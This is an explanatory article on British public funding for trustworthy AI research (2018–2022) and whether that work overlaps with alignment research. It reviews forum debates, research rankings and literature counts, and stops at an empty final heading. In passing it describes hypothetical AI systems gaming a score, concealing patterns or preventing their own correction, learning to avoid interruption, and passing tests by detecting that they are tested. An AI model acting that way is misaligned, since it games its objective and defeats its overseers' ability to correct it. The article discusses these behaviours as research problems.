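# UK public research funding for trustworthy and reliable AI, 2018–2022, and its overlap with alignment research

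## British public funding for AI research and the alignment field, 2018–2022

Between 2018 and 2022 the British government put £179 million into three large research programmes in artificial intelligence (AI): £100 million for sixteen centres for training doctoral students, £46 million for the Turing AI Fellowships for rising and established researchers, and £33 million for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS), a programme on software and robots that act with little or no human control. Part of this money funded work on making AI systems reliable, proving that they meet their designers' requirements, and giving the public good reason to trust them.

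Over the same years a small research community, much of it in Oxford, Cambridge and London, worked on alignment, the problem of making AI systems, especially very capable ones, pursue what people intend. These researchers took up the problem because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. They shared much of their vocabulary with the researchers publicly funded to work on trustworthy AI, and people have disagreed about whether the two groups were doing the same work. If they were, Britain was a sizeable public funder of alignment research some years before it set out to be one. Otherwise, alignment research in Britain depended mostly on private donors and one company.

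### How UKRI and EPSRC award money

Most of the £179 million passed through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which the government set up in 2018. UKRI brings together seven research councils, each covering different disciplines, with Research England, which supports English universities, and Innovate UK, which supports companies. It is the country's largest single public funder of research (National Audit Office, *UK Research and Innovation*, 2025), and its budget was £9.6 billion in 2023–24. The most relevant council here is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), whose field includes computer science.

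Ministers set UKRI's budget and objectives, but the Haldane principle, which has statutory force, keeps them out of decisions on individual projects. A research council makes those decisions, and only after independent experts have judged a project's quality and likely impact. EPSRC describes this as its legal duty in *What happens after you submit your proposal*.

A university group first submits a proposal. Experts from Britain and abroad review it against published criteria, and the applicants can usually reply. A panel then compares the proposals and recommends which to fund, according to UKRI's *How we make decisions*. At EPSRC, the panel ranks the proposals by merit, and a senior manager, the head of theme, decides how far down the list to fund. The average competitive UKRI grant in 2022–23 was £0.5 million, so a £33 million programme is large by comparison.

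Researchers choose the subjects of ordinary grants. The government can influence the subject through targeted calls, in which EPSRC sets a subject and a budget in advance and then holds a competition. *How we allocate our research budget* lists government priorities as one reason for such a call. The three programmes varied widely in how broad their subjects were. The doctoral centres covered AI as a whole. Universities proposed the themes, the centres recruited the students, and each student chose a thesis topic with a supervisor. A student could therefore write a thesis on alignment without anyone in government having asked for one. A programme's title is thus weak evidence of the research it funded, and relying on it can lead to overestimating or underestimating the amount of alignment research.

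### From the Hall–Pesenti review to TAS

In October 2017, Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then head of the company BenevolentTech, published a review for the government. *Growing the artificial intelligence industry in the UK* (Hall and Pesenti, 2017) made recommendations on skills, data, research and business adoption of AI. The government responded in April 2018 with the AI Sector Deal, an agreement with industry and universities worth up to £0.95 billion, of which £603 million was new money.

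The UK government made an economic case for its *AI Sector Deal*. Ministers wrote that AI might add £200 billion to the economy by 2030, a tenth of national output, but that Britain had too few trained people to take advantage of this. They promised £100 million for doctoral training and a fellowship scheme to attract good researchers and keep those already in the country.

The government announced the sixteen Centres for Doctoral Training in February 2019, according to its *AI Sector Deal one year on*. UKRI dates the investment itself to 2018, and the government's *Achievements under the AI Sector Deal* (2021) gives the sum as "up to" £100 million. Companies and other partners added £78 million and the universities £23 million, which explains why some announcements give a figure of £200 million. The centres were to train about 1,000 students across fourteen universities. In the list of centres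 in UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence*, two of the sixteen names refer to safety, trust or accountability: Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence, at King's College London and Imperial College London, and Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI, at Bath. Four centres deal with medicine and biology, two with the environment, two with language and speech, and one with music.

The fellowships came in three rounds. In October 2019 the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, appointed the first five fellows with £8.5 million, and ministers offered a further £37.5 million for later rounds. The UK government's *Government backs next generation of scientists to transform healthcare* gives both figures. UKRI named fifteen mid-career "acceleration" fellows in November 2020 and five "world-leading" researchers in October 2021. The UK government's *Turing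 Artificial Intelligence Fellowships* lists thirty names because another £20 million paid for five more fellows in 2023 and 2024.

Of the original twenty-five project titles, six contain the word "safe", "robust" or "trustworthy", and in one of those six the word describes a method of simulation. The other nineteen projects cover subjects such as radio astronomy, the design of molecules, cancer medicine and computing with light. The government still expected the acceleration fellows to attend to safe and ethical AI throughout their research, whatever its subject.

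TAS, by contrast, had trustworthiness as its subject. UKRI announced the programme in late October 2019 (on the 28th, according to Research Professional News), and the publicity focused on robots that might one day bring elderly people their meals and remind them to take their medicine. Computer Weekly, in *UK government announces new funding for robot development*, also reported the government's hopes for self-driving cars, 320,000 jobs and £51 billion in economic benefits, and its view that a lack of public trust stood in the way. Official documents give the budget as either £33 million or £34 million. Both refer to the same sum, which Technopolis' *Strategic Priorities Fund (SPF) Final Evaluation* (2026) gives more precisely as £33.9 million.

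The idea for TAS came through Big Ideas, an EPSRC scheme for developing large programmes. The money came from the Strategic Priorities Fund, which held £831 million outside the councils' own budgets and supported 34 programmes. The fund's purposes included supporting interdisciplinary research and research that serves government priorities, and the choice of partners for TAS reflects both. UKRI's *Strategic Priorities Fund* lists EPSRC, the research councils for the humanities and for the social sciences, and the UK Space Agency.

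The programme started work in 2020. In June, EPSRC gave £12 million to a coordinating Hub at the University of Southampton, with King's College London and Nottingham as partners. Later that year, UKRI launched six research projects, called Nodes, on functionality, resilience, security, trust, verifiability, and governance and regulation.

TAS accounts for less than a fifth of the £179 million. Most of the other £146 million paid for AI research in general, so treating the full total as British spending on AI safety overstates that spending several times over. The state's total spending on AI research was higher than £179 million. In the Sector Deal, the government also counted £300 million that EPSRC had set aside for data science and AI, and listed 159 ordinary EPSRC grants in AI worth £83 million. Some of those grants may well have paid for work on reliability.

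### Reliable, verified and aligned: the example of a delivery drone

Under the definition that accompanied the launch of the TAS Hub, an autonomous system takes in information about its surroundings, learns, adapts and makes decisions with little or no human control. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) includes drones among its examples. A parcel-delivery drone will help distinguish several terms that people often confuse.

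Reliability means that a system consistently does what it is supposed to do in the conditions it meets. A drone that brings 9,990 out of 10,000 parcels to the right door is reliable. Robustness means that a system continues to perform well when conditions differ from those its makers built or trained it for. A drone that learned to recognise landing spots from photographs taken in summer could be reliable but not robust, because it may work for months without a fault and then fail on the first morning of snow.

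A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. "Be careful with the battery" is too vague to count. "Whenever the charge falls below 20%, the drone must land at its base before the charge reaches zero" is precise enough to write as a formula:

G (charge < 20% → (charge > 0 U landed at base))

Here G stands for "at every moment" and U for "until", and the arrow means "if the first part holds, so must the second".

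Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies such a formula. The model is a simplified description of the drone: the positions it can occupy, the charge it can hold, the winds it can meet, and the rules by which one situation leads to the next. If the model has a finite number of situations, a program can check every one the drone could reach, and either confirm that the rule holds in all of them or return a sequence of steps that breaks it. Test flights cannot do this because they cover only the cases that somebody tried. However, the proof applies only to the model. If the engineers assumed headwinds of up to 40 kilometres an hour and a storm brings 60, the drone can still come down in a field even though the proof is correct.

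For that reason, no aviation regulator would accept the proof alone. Assurance is the body of evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the drone, it would include flight logs, test results and maintenance records as well as the battery proof. A drone with good assurance is trustworthy, meaning that it deserves trust, but the people under its flight path may or may not trust it.

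Alignment raises a further difficulty. The delivery company might want to serve its customers well, but train its scheduling software on a score that adds one point for each parcel delivered and subtracts ten for each complaint. The software could then reach a high score by never sending a drone to the streets where people complain most. Every flight would be safe, the battery rule would hold, and nothing would have broken down, but the software would be misaligned because the score differs from what the company intended.

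The software is reliable if "supposed to" in the definition of reliability refers to the written score, but not if it refers to what the company intended. On the second reading, alignment is part of reliability. A fair amount of the disagreement about the British programmes comes from people reading the phrase differently.

Delivery software that neglects some streets is fairly easy to fix, because somebody notices and changes how it is scored. Alignment researchers were considering a harder case, in which a system far more capable than its operators might predict that such a change would lower its score. It would then have a reason to conceal the pattern or prevent the correction.

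### The alignment research community in Britain

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the worry at length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that skill at reaching goals does not guarantee good goals, so a very capable system could pursue something nobody would endorse. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on, gathers resources and keeps its goal unchanged. A small mistake in the goal could therefore become impossible to correct once the system is more capable than the people in charge of it. Critics replied that such systems were a long way off, or that the argument was a poor description of how engineers build machines. People who found the argument persuasive thought work on the problem had to start before such systems existed.

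Three British institutions did much of this research, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Nick Bostrom founded the Oxford institute in 2005 to study the largest risks to humanity, and the university closed it in 2024. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded the Cambridge centre in 2012. Its researchers studied engineered pandemics and environmental collapse as well as AI, and gave much of their attention to policy.

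The third was a team inside DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014 and that ministers presented in the Sector Deal as a national success. DeepMind's safety researchers worked on technical problems, sometimes with Oxford. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute studied how to interrupt a learning system without teaching it to avoid interruption. If operators keep calling the drone back from one district, for example, it should not learn to stay out of their reach. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods already have this property and that others need to be modified.

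Estimates at the time put the number of alignment researchers at no more than a few hundred worldwide, and private donors paid for much of the work outside companies. The British government acknowledged the field's concerns in a single sentence of its National AI Strategy of September 2021, stating that it took the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI seriously.

Some of its language had appeared in the research councils earlier. When the TAS Hub opened in 2020, Anna Angus-Smyth, EPSRC's head of AI and robotics, said that the programme should make autonomous systems safe, reliable and resilient, and that they should "operate in line with human values". An alignment researcher could have used the same phrase, but her stated reason was that more trustworthy systems would face fewer barriers to adoption by society and industry. Neither the similar wording nor the different motive shows much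 about whether the programme's research overlapped with alignment, because people with different concerns can end up solving the same problem.

### Three tests of overlap

It helps to ask separately about subject, people and money.

The two groups overlap in subject if they studied the same problems, as shown by their project descriptions, methods and published results. Shared terms such as "robust" or "safety" are not enough evidence, because a proof about a drone's battery and a method for keeping a highly capable system open to correction can both be described as safety research and have little else in common.

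Overlap in people means that the same researchers took part in both publicly funded AI research and alignment research. Examples would include a doctoral student with a public stipend who wrote a thesis on alignment, or a Turing fellow who published with DeepMind's safety team. The evidence for this kind of overlap is the names on student lists, papers and staff pages.

Funding overlaps when the same funder supports both kinds of research, either because a research council funds alignment work or because a donor to alignment research also funds a group in one of the public programmes. This is probably the easiest of the tests to pass and the least informative, since a funder can support two projects whose researchers never read each other's papers.

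The answers can differ. For example, two engineers may solve the same problem in the same year without having met, and a student may work on alignment in a centre set up to teach another subject.

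## Does ordinary academic research on reliable AI count as alignment research?

Alignment researchers were already arguing in 2020 about whether academics in neighbouring fields were working on their problem. The fullest exchange took place on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that tries to find where money and labour do the most good. The movement supplied many of the field's early donors and researchers, who often argued that so few people worked on alignment that one more would make a large difference. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, Gavin Leech (2020) replied that the usual headcounts were too low because they left out nearly everyone at universities. Leech was a PhD student at the time and declared this as a conflict of interest.

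The counts he objected to were small. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity close to the movement, estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. A year later Seb Farquhar estimated the field's spending at $9.09 million, with a footnote that excluded people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons. That would have excluded most British researchers on trustworthy AI.

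### The case for counting it

Leech defined AI safety as anything that helps to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. On this definition a researcher's motive is irrelevant. A proof by somebody who had never given a thought to superintelligence would count if it turned out to help. His argument had five steps:

1. The dedicated field is small, even beside a single academic subfield.
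2. Some research on making AI more capable also makes existing systems safer.
3. Some research on making existing systems safer also helps with the long-term problem.
4. The long-term problem therefore gets more attention than the usual counts suggest.
5. Universities will probably do more of this work over time, and may eventually dwarf the dedicated field.

Robustness was his example of research that serves both capability and safety. A delivery drone that fails the first time it snows is both dangerous and a poor product, so its maker has two reasons to fix it. He cited transparency, the study of what a trained system has learned and what its goals are, as the link between existing systems and future ones. Transparency was fashionable in universities in 2020, and it was a core mechanism in six of the eleven proposals for aligning AGI that the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had recently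 summarised.

The contested part is the link between existing and future systems, which Leech called the "mid-term safety hypothesis". In its weak form, the hypothesis is that at least some work on current systems will transfer to the alignment of AGI. The very weak form is that this work will help in some way, even if the techniques themselves don't transfer. It might produce AI tools for aligning more advanced AI, train people who later move into the field, or persuade sceptics. Leech had found that specialists who doubted the whole problem took it more seriously after seeing Victoria Krakovna's list of "specification gaming", cases in which a system earned a high score by doing something its designers did not want.

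A single useful paper would make either form of the claim true, so both are hard to deny but establish very little on their own. They imply only that the academic contribution is above zero, and the claim that it is large needs separate support.

Leech tried to estimate the academic contribution conservatively. Perhaps a third of the dedicated field's work happened at universities, including the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and he counted all of it as dedicated rather than academic. He left out companies, social scientists and every academic discipline except computer science. He also ignored several advantages of universities: their senior researchers can train junior ones, the average academic can influence policy and hundreds of students, and they can draw on government money, of which the British programmes are an example.

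He then checked whether mainstream research had produced anything useful to alignment and, without a systematic search, found nine examples. They included AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally rational learning agent; inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what somebody wants from how they behave; and adversarial training, in which engineers train a system on inputs chosen to fool it. He also mentioned the Stanford Center for AI Safety, whose researchers worked on many of the relevant topics without mentioning AGI or alignment.

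### The estimate, worked through

To turn the argument into a number, Leech put the academic computer scientists working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000, and estimated what share of their work bears on long-term safety. He called that share SR and broke it down as follows:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first bracket covers people trying to make AI more capable. C is their share of all AI research, CS is the share of their work that also helps with short-term safety, and SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety. The second bracket covers people working on short-term safety directly. S is their share of AI research, and the formula multiplies it by the same SL. Multiplying SR by the number of academics gives a headcount. Leech then applied an 80% discount, counting five academics doing adjacent work as one person working explicitly on AGI. He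 thought this discount was very high and chose it for the sake of argument.

As an illustration, with values that are not Leech's, suppose there are 90,000 academics, 90% of AI research is on capabilities (C = 0.9), 5% of that capabilities research helps with short-term safety (CS = 0.05), another 2% of AI research is directly on short-term safety (S = 0.02), and a tenth of short-term safety work carries over to the long term (SL = 0.1). The first bracket is then 0.0045 and the second is 0.002. Their sum is 0.0065, which corresponds to 585 of the 90,000 academics. After the discount, they are equivalent to 117 dedicated researchers.

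For comparison, a writer known as Larks reviews the field each year for donors, and Leech counted about 110 researchers in the review who had published in 2019. By these numbers, the universities contributed about as much as the entire dedicated field. More than two thirds of the universities' contribution came from people who worked on capabilities and were not trying to make anything safer.

If only 1% of short-term safety work carries over (SL = 0.01), the 585 academics become about 59, and the 117 dedicated researchers become about 12. SL appears in both brackets, so the result is proportional to it. With the other values unchanged, academics match the 110 researchers in Larks's review only if SL is at least 9.4%. Nobody had measured SL in 2020, and a reasonable person could have proposed 20% or 0.5%.

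The size of the dedicated field is also uncertain, though less so. Leech listed several counts. Since late 2018, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on alignment, and to his knowledge 37 of them worked on it full time. A mailing group for people interested in AI safety had 400 members, almost all junior. A database called AI Watch listed 778 people, many inactive or working on other risks. The worked example's figure of 117 is about three times the lowest of these counts and 15% of the highest.

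He warned against trusting his model's average outputs, and later concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems about right if the argument is taken to show only that a small overlap with a very large field can matter. It does not show that the overlap is as large as a tenth.

The formula should give TAS a higher relevant share than average AI research, because the programme is about trustworthiness. If all its work counted as short-term safety, SR would equal SL. With SL at a tenth, £3.3 million of the £33 million would have gone to work relevant to alignment, and after the 80% discount this would be worth about £0.7 million of dedicated research. These figures are again illustrative, but they suggest that the programme's title matters less than one might expect. The relevant share would be about fifteen times that of average AI research, at 10% rather than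 0.65%, but most of the money would still have gone to work not relevant to alignment.

### The case for focused attention

In a comment on Leech's essay, the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris put perhaps 30% weight on Leech being roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought it more likely that adjacent work should be discounted much more heavily. He wrote that alignment "probably requires really focused attention", and that people working on something else will probably not help much with its core problems. He estimated that the dedicated field had done something like 70% of the work, weighted by value.

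On that estimate, the 110 researchers in the dedicated field did 70% of the valuable work and everyone else did 30%, which is equivalent to about 47 more dedicated researchers. Counting the 585 academics in the worked example as 47 requires a discount of 92% instead of 80%.

The argument for focus is stronger than the figure. An engineer who makes a drone's scheduling software reliable can stop when it passes every test that matters to the delivery company. Alignment researchers worry about a system that passes because it detects that it is being tested. The engineer will not run into this problem, because the drone is not capable enough to cause it, and no customer would pay for a solution. If the core alignment problems are of this kind, many thousands of people can improve reliability for decades without working on them. Leech acknowledged in his caveats that if short-term and long-term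 safety are separate classes of problem, the relevance of the adjacent work is close to zero.

Shlegeris also used Leech's own examples against him. The nine academic contributions came from about two decades of work, yet Leech thought two works from a single year of the dedicated field were more significant than any of them. He had picked those two from about 50 papers or equivalents in Larks's 2019 review. One was the analysis of mesa-optimisers, trained systems that themselves pursue a goal, possibly a different one from the goal their designers trained them on. Leech replied that he had only happened to come across his nine, and that there must be many more if even he could think of nine. His reply is fair, but both men are still relying on impressions.

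Leech had counted senior academics as an advantage of universities, because the dedicated alignment field had too few people who could supervise. Shlegeris had the impression that most people doing safety research at universities had advisers without much insight into long-term alignment. If he was right, a shortage of suitable supervisors would have limited how many students at the British doctoral centres could do good work on alignment, even if they were free to choose it.

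Other commenters added objections that do not depend on anyone's estimate of quality:

- One pointed out that nobody would call animal welfare a crowded cause because universities employ so many zoologists, even though zoologists study questions that matter to it. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours made the general point that most causes benefit from neighbouring research, so Leech's argument makes alignment look less neglected than other causes only if its neighbours help it more than theirs do.
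- Another noted that some parts of safety are complements. If a safe system has to be both robust and aligned, then a great deal of work on robustness cannot make up for a lack of work on alignment, and adding up researchers as though they were interchangeable gives a misleading total.
- A third objected that most academic AI research advances capabilities at least as much as safety, whereas nearly all dedicated research favours safety. The same commenter thought formal verification of little use until somebody can write down a specification of "aligned".

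Vojta Kovařík, whom Leech had thanked for comments on the essay, asked how much less useful a piece of work is when its author has never considered the risk of catastrophe. He would not have been surprised by a loss of 10% or of 98%. In the worked example, a 98% loss makes the 585 academics equivalent to about 12 dedicated researchers, the same result as cutting SL to a hundredth. Kovařík found the higher figure hopeful, because if motive makes that much difference, persuading existing academics to take an interest in alignment would be very valuable.

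Transparency is the one disputed topic where both sides can look at the same research. A commenter who was bringing AI models into hospital radiology told Leech that at least 90% of work on explaining AI systems had very little value for understanding how they work. In his view, most of it produced after-the-fact explanations to increase users' trust, often without measuring whether trust rose or whether the system deserved it. He cited experiments by Adebayo and colleagues and by Hase and colleagues, in which popular explanation methods failed to reveal a model's workings or did little to help people predict its behaviour. Leech agreed that conflating "trust" and "trustworthiness" was harmful, and said he tended to ignore research on explainable AI. By his own standards, then, even the strongest example of overlap is considerably smaller than it first appears.

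The same question came up in the comments on a later essay, *The role of academia in AI Safety*, whose author wanted alignment to become a respected academic field. One commenter said that a disproportionate share of progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, had come from Chris Olah and his collaborators at the companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The author replied that the most important advances in interpretability as a whole had come from universities, such as LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction. Both statements can be true, since Olah's group and the inventors of LIME and SHAP were trying to find out different things. The overlap between universities and the alignment field is therefore large if interpretability is counted as a single subject, but smaller if research is grouped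 by what the researchers wanted to know.

### Critch's ranking of research areas

Leech took his list of relevant academic subjects from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, usually called ARCHES, a research agenda that Andrew Critch and David Krueger had published the same year. Critch and Krueger introduced the idea of "prepotent" AI, meaning AI so advanced that people could not stop it, whether or not it matched human abilities in every area. Leech relied on the implication that if such AI could cause a catastrophe without being generally intelligent, research on less general systems becomes more relevant. ARCHES also drew attention to situations with many people and many AI systems. Critch and Krueger expected companies to have good commercial reasons to make one system serve one customer, but fewer reasons to worry about what happens when millions of such systems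 interact.

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Critch then rated ten existing research areas on how much a contribution to each would help prevent risks as serious as human extinction. He called the scores "entirely subjective". He also scored how much each area teaches people thinking about such risks, and how neglected it was. A high neglect score means that too few people were working on the area.

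| Research area | Helpfulness (of 10) | Educational value (of 10) | Neglect in 2020 (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice (methods for group decisions) | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decisions and agency) | 3 | 8 | 8 |
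| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Robustness, one of Leech's main examples, shares the lowest score, 1. Critch expected companies to pay for it anyway, because they cannot sell products that fail outside the laboratory, and he thought its researchers gave too little thought to the society the products would operate in. Preference learning, the study of how a system can learn what people want, also scores 1, although it was close to the centre of the dedicated field. Critch granted that it helps with alignment, but he thought it would most likely be used to model consumers. He also thought that progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on rules for them.

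The high scores follow from Critch's view that governments find it hard to require something of a company when the company can say it is technically impossible. On this view, once researchers have shown that an AI system's decisions can be explained, or that somebody can be held accountable for them, a law requiring this becomes reasonable. Critch thought that preparing for such demands ten to thirty years ahead was the most important thing a computer scientist could do against existential risk.

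Critch's scores therefore do not fully support either side. He put several largely academic subjects well above the alignment community's favourite topics, which counts against the view that only dedicated researchers contribute. Applied to TAS, his scores would place work on accountability and regulation ahead of work on robustness, the reverse of the order most engineers would probably give. However, he was scoring existential safety, which he distinguished from alignment, and he marked research down when he expected it to speed up the use of AI. A score of 1 is therefore poor evidence that a technique would not carry over to more capable systems.

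One of Critch's arguments suggests that reliability matters more than his score for it implies. Suppose an AI system performs an operation a million times and must avoid disaster every time. Critch calculated that to be just 55% sure it will, one has to be 99.99994% sure of each instance. An operation that was safe in its first thousand controlled trials may not be safe when the setting changes. This is a problem of robustness, and it was his main reason for thinking that people who worry about extinction could learn from the subject.

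### Literature reviews of "AI safety"

Since 2025, several groups have tried to establish what AI safety research consists of. Their answers depend mostly on how they decided what to include.

The broadest definition of AI safety includes any research that prevents or reduces harm from AI systems. According to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), something like this definition is ubiquitous among safety researchers. The influential agenda *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose authors included people from the alignment community, described the field as concerned with unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Much of TAS would qualify under that description, as would a delivery company's work to prepare its drones for snow.

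The most thorough review along these lines is *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from eleven influential ones, then screened nearly 2,800 candidates and kept 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled data or blurred images. The smallest, which they called undesirable behaviour, covered systems that modify themselves, bypass their own reward signal or resist correction, and also included the papers on existential risk. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without experiments.

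Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety grows naturally out of older engineering for aircraft, medicines and power stations, and that people should stop identifying it with the risk of extinction. Their evidence supports part of Leech's case. There is a large body of peer-reviewed work on making AI systems reliable, and its authors say that they want AI to be safe. (Gyevnar's own doctorate had money from one of the sixteen British centres, the one for natural language processing at Edinburgh.)

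The review does not support the claim that this work helps with alignment. A search for the word "robust" will find papers on robustness, but the review does not measure how many of them were later useful to anyone trying to align a more capable system. If anything, the ranking of the eight groups by size supports Shlegeris's view, since the problems closest to the core of alignment made up the smallest share. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also underrepresented the dedicated field, because they left out the online forums where many of its members published, included few papers that had not been peer reviewed, and ended their search in November 2023.

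A larger count gives a rough check on the worked example's illustrative value of 2% for S. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 using lists of keywords, then had a language model check the matches. They classed 2,874 papers as purely about safety, which is 2.8% of the total and not far from the illustrative value. That share is probably a little high for AI research in general, because three of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics, safety or trustworthiness.

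Roytburg and Miller's main finding was that about 83% of co-author links stayed within safety or within ethics, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two. This is good evidence that researchers with overlapping concerns can work separately for years. However, papers on robustness and papers on deceptive AI both count as safety in this study, so its figures cannot show whether the people who wrote about robustness ever worked with those who wrote about deceptive AI.

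Some researchers draw the boundary by institution instead. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) extends an existing collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and some individuals. Most of the laboratories are companies or organisations that the alignment community would recognise, such as Anthropic, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the list also includes a university group, the Autonomous Agents Research Group. This method is closer to Shlegeris's idea of a dedicated field. It has the opposite fault to a keyword search, because it can miss a useful paper by an academic who is not on the list.

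The topics of safety research have also changed. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), robustness, defence against attacks, the control of capabilities and threat modelling together rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, while agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. The early shares are unreliable because some years had fewer than 50 papers in the count, and a falling share need not mean fewer papers. Even so, the direction is clear, and the paper links it to the arrival of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Safety researchers now spend much more of their time on problems that a reliability engineer would recognise, so an overlap is more plausible after 2022 than during the British programmes.

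*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* compares alignment papers with the standards of safety engineering. In a pilot for that study (2026), none of the papers coded had independent verification, although they did well at stating their own limitations. If AI safety were a continuation of safety engineering, one would expect it to have adopted this important practice. A pilot is thin evidence, but the result fits the view that the two fields had stayed apart, and it suggests that reliability engineers could still contribute independent verification.

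### What evidence would separate the two views

The disagreement depends on SL and the discount, and researchers could now estimate both better than anyone did in 2020. They could draw a random sample of papers on robustness, verification and transparency from those years, remove the authors' names, and ask alignment researchers whether they or their colleagues had ever used the results. Enough time has passed since 2020 to check for actual use instead of forecasting it. If one paper in ten had proved useful, Leech's estimate would be about right; if only one in a hundred had, adjacent work would have been a minor help. The judges should include some academics from outside the alignment community, since its members have an interest in the answer.

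One could also list the methods that AI developers now use to align and monitor their systems, and trace each to its origin. Unlike the headcounts, this would take account of value as well as numbers. Leech wanted a list of this kind and asked Shlegeris whether one existed. Leech also said that his model could become extremely useful if anybody replaced the headcount with some measure of productivity. Stephen McAleese later restated the argument in much the same form, without such a measure, in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* (2023). He argued that academia is so large that even a heavily discounted contribution remains large.

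Leech said that his conclusion depended on whether AGI would come from scaling up existing machine learning methods. The most capable systems of the following years did come from those methods, which favours the view that academic research on neural networks can carry over. It gives less support to the relevance of research on robots that follow explicit rules, a substantial part of British work on autonomous systems. It also doesn't answer Shlegeris's main point, because researchers can still ask the wrong question about the right kind of system.

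His fifth step, that universities would take up more of the work, now looks stronger. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years. She also said that academics were suspicious of the alignment community, as they would be of someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Rising interest after 2022 is not evidence of what academics were doing earlier, but such distrust would help explain why some of them avoided the word "alignment" even where the work was similar.

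A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* expected that if a donor endowed a professorship in AGI safety, the university would let its professors carry on as before and add "AGI safety" to their press releases and CVs. The same could happen with "trustworthy" in publicly funded programmes. Comparing what the funded groups published before and after their awards would show whether a programme had changed anybody's research, and would keep relabelled work from being counted as an addition to the field.

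## The programme leaders' case for starting with systems people already use

The people who designed and led TAS and the doctoral centre in Safe and Trusted AI (STAI) mostly justified their work by pointing to driverless cars, robots, medicine and automated decisions about loans. None of their published reasons depends on a forecast of when AGI will arrive, so an alignment researcher could accept all of them and still think the programmes were working on a different problem.

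UKRI (2021) gave the fullest version of this case in a call for research on who is responsible for what an autonomous system does. Industry already used such systems in controlled conditions. Outside those conditions, a system encounters more people and many more variables, and may behave unexpectedly. An accident could hurt people and make the public less willing to accept any autonomous system, and Britain could then lose the benefits of the safe ones too.

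### Public rejection, missing evidence and the organisation around a machine

The TAS Hub's founders had precedents for this fear. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub*, published by Horizon, a research institute at Nottingham, gives genetically modified crops and fracking as cases where public opinion dramatically affected an industry. Most scientific academies judged the approved crops as safe to eat as ordinary ones, so the public may have refused something that deserved its trust. Fracking in Lancashire, by contrast, caused earth tremors that people could feel. A programme that wants to avoid both outcomes has to make systems safer and give people good grounds for believing that they are safe.

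Those grounds include certification, which was difficult because nobody had written down what a regulator should check. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) collected examples from a workshop that TAS researchers held in September 2021. Under Rule 163 of the Highway Code, a driver who has overtaken should move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. A learner picks up what this means from an instructor, but the designer of a driverless car needs something much closer to a distance and a speed, and a regulator cannot test the car against the rule until somebody has supplied them. Specifying a robot that helps a frail person around the house is harder still, because the robot has to work out what the person believes and intends from patchy sensor data.

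In medicine, good scores could be misleading. Software for reading mammograms seemed to match human experts in some trials, but raised too many false alarms to replace the usual reading by two radiologists. Some systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays scored well by using irrelevant features of the images instead of signs of the disease. The delivery software that avoids streets where people complain has a similar fault. Hospitals and regulators had to deal with this kind of fault in 2021, in products far less capable than the systems alignment researchers feared.

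UKRI's call also covered the legal, organisational and social setting in which people use AI systems. That setting mattered in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The car's software had misclassified her and misjudged her path, and by the time it predicted a crash it could no longer avoid one. American investigators nevertheless gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system. Uber's safety culture had made it more likely that operators would rely on the car too much. Better software might have saved Herzberg, but Uber might also have prevented her death by doing more to keep its operators alert.

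### Trustworthy in principle, trusted in practice

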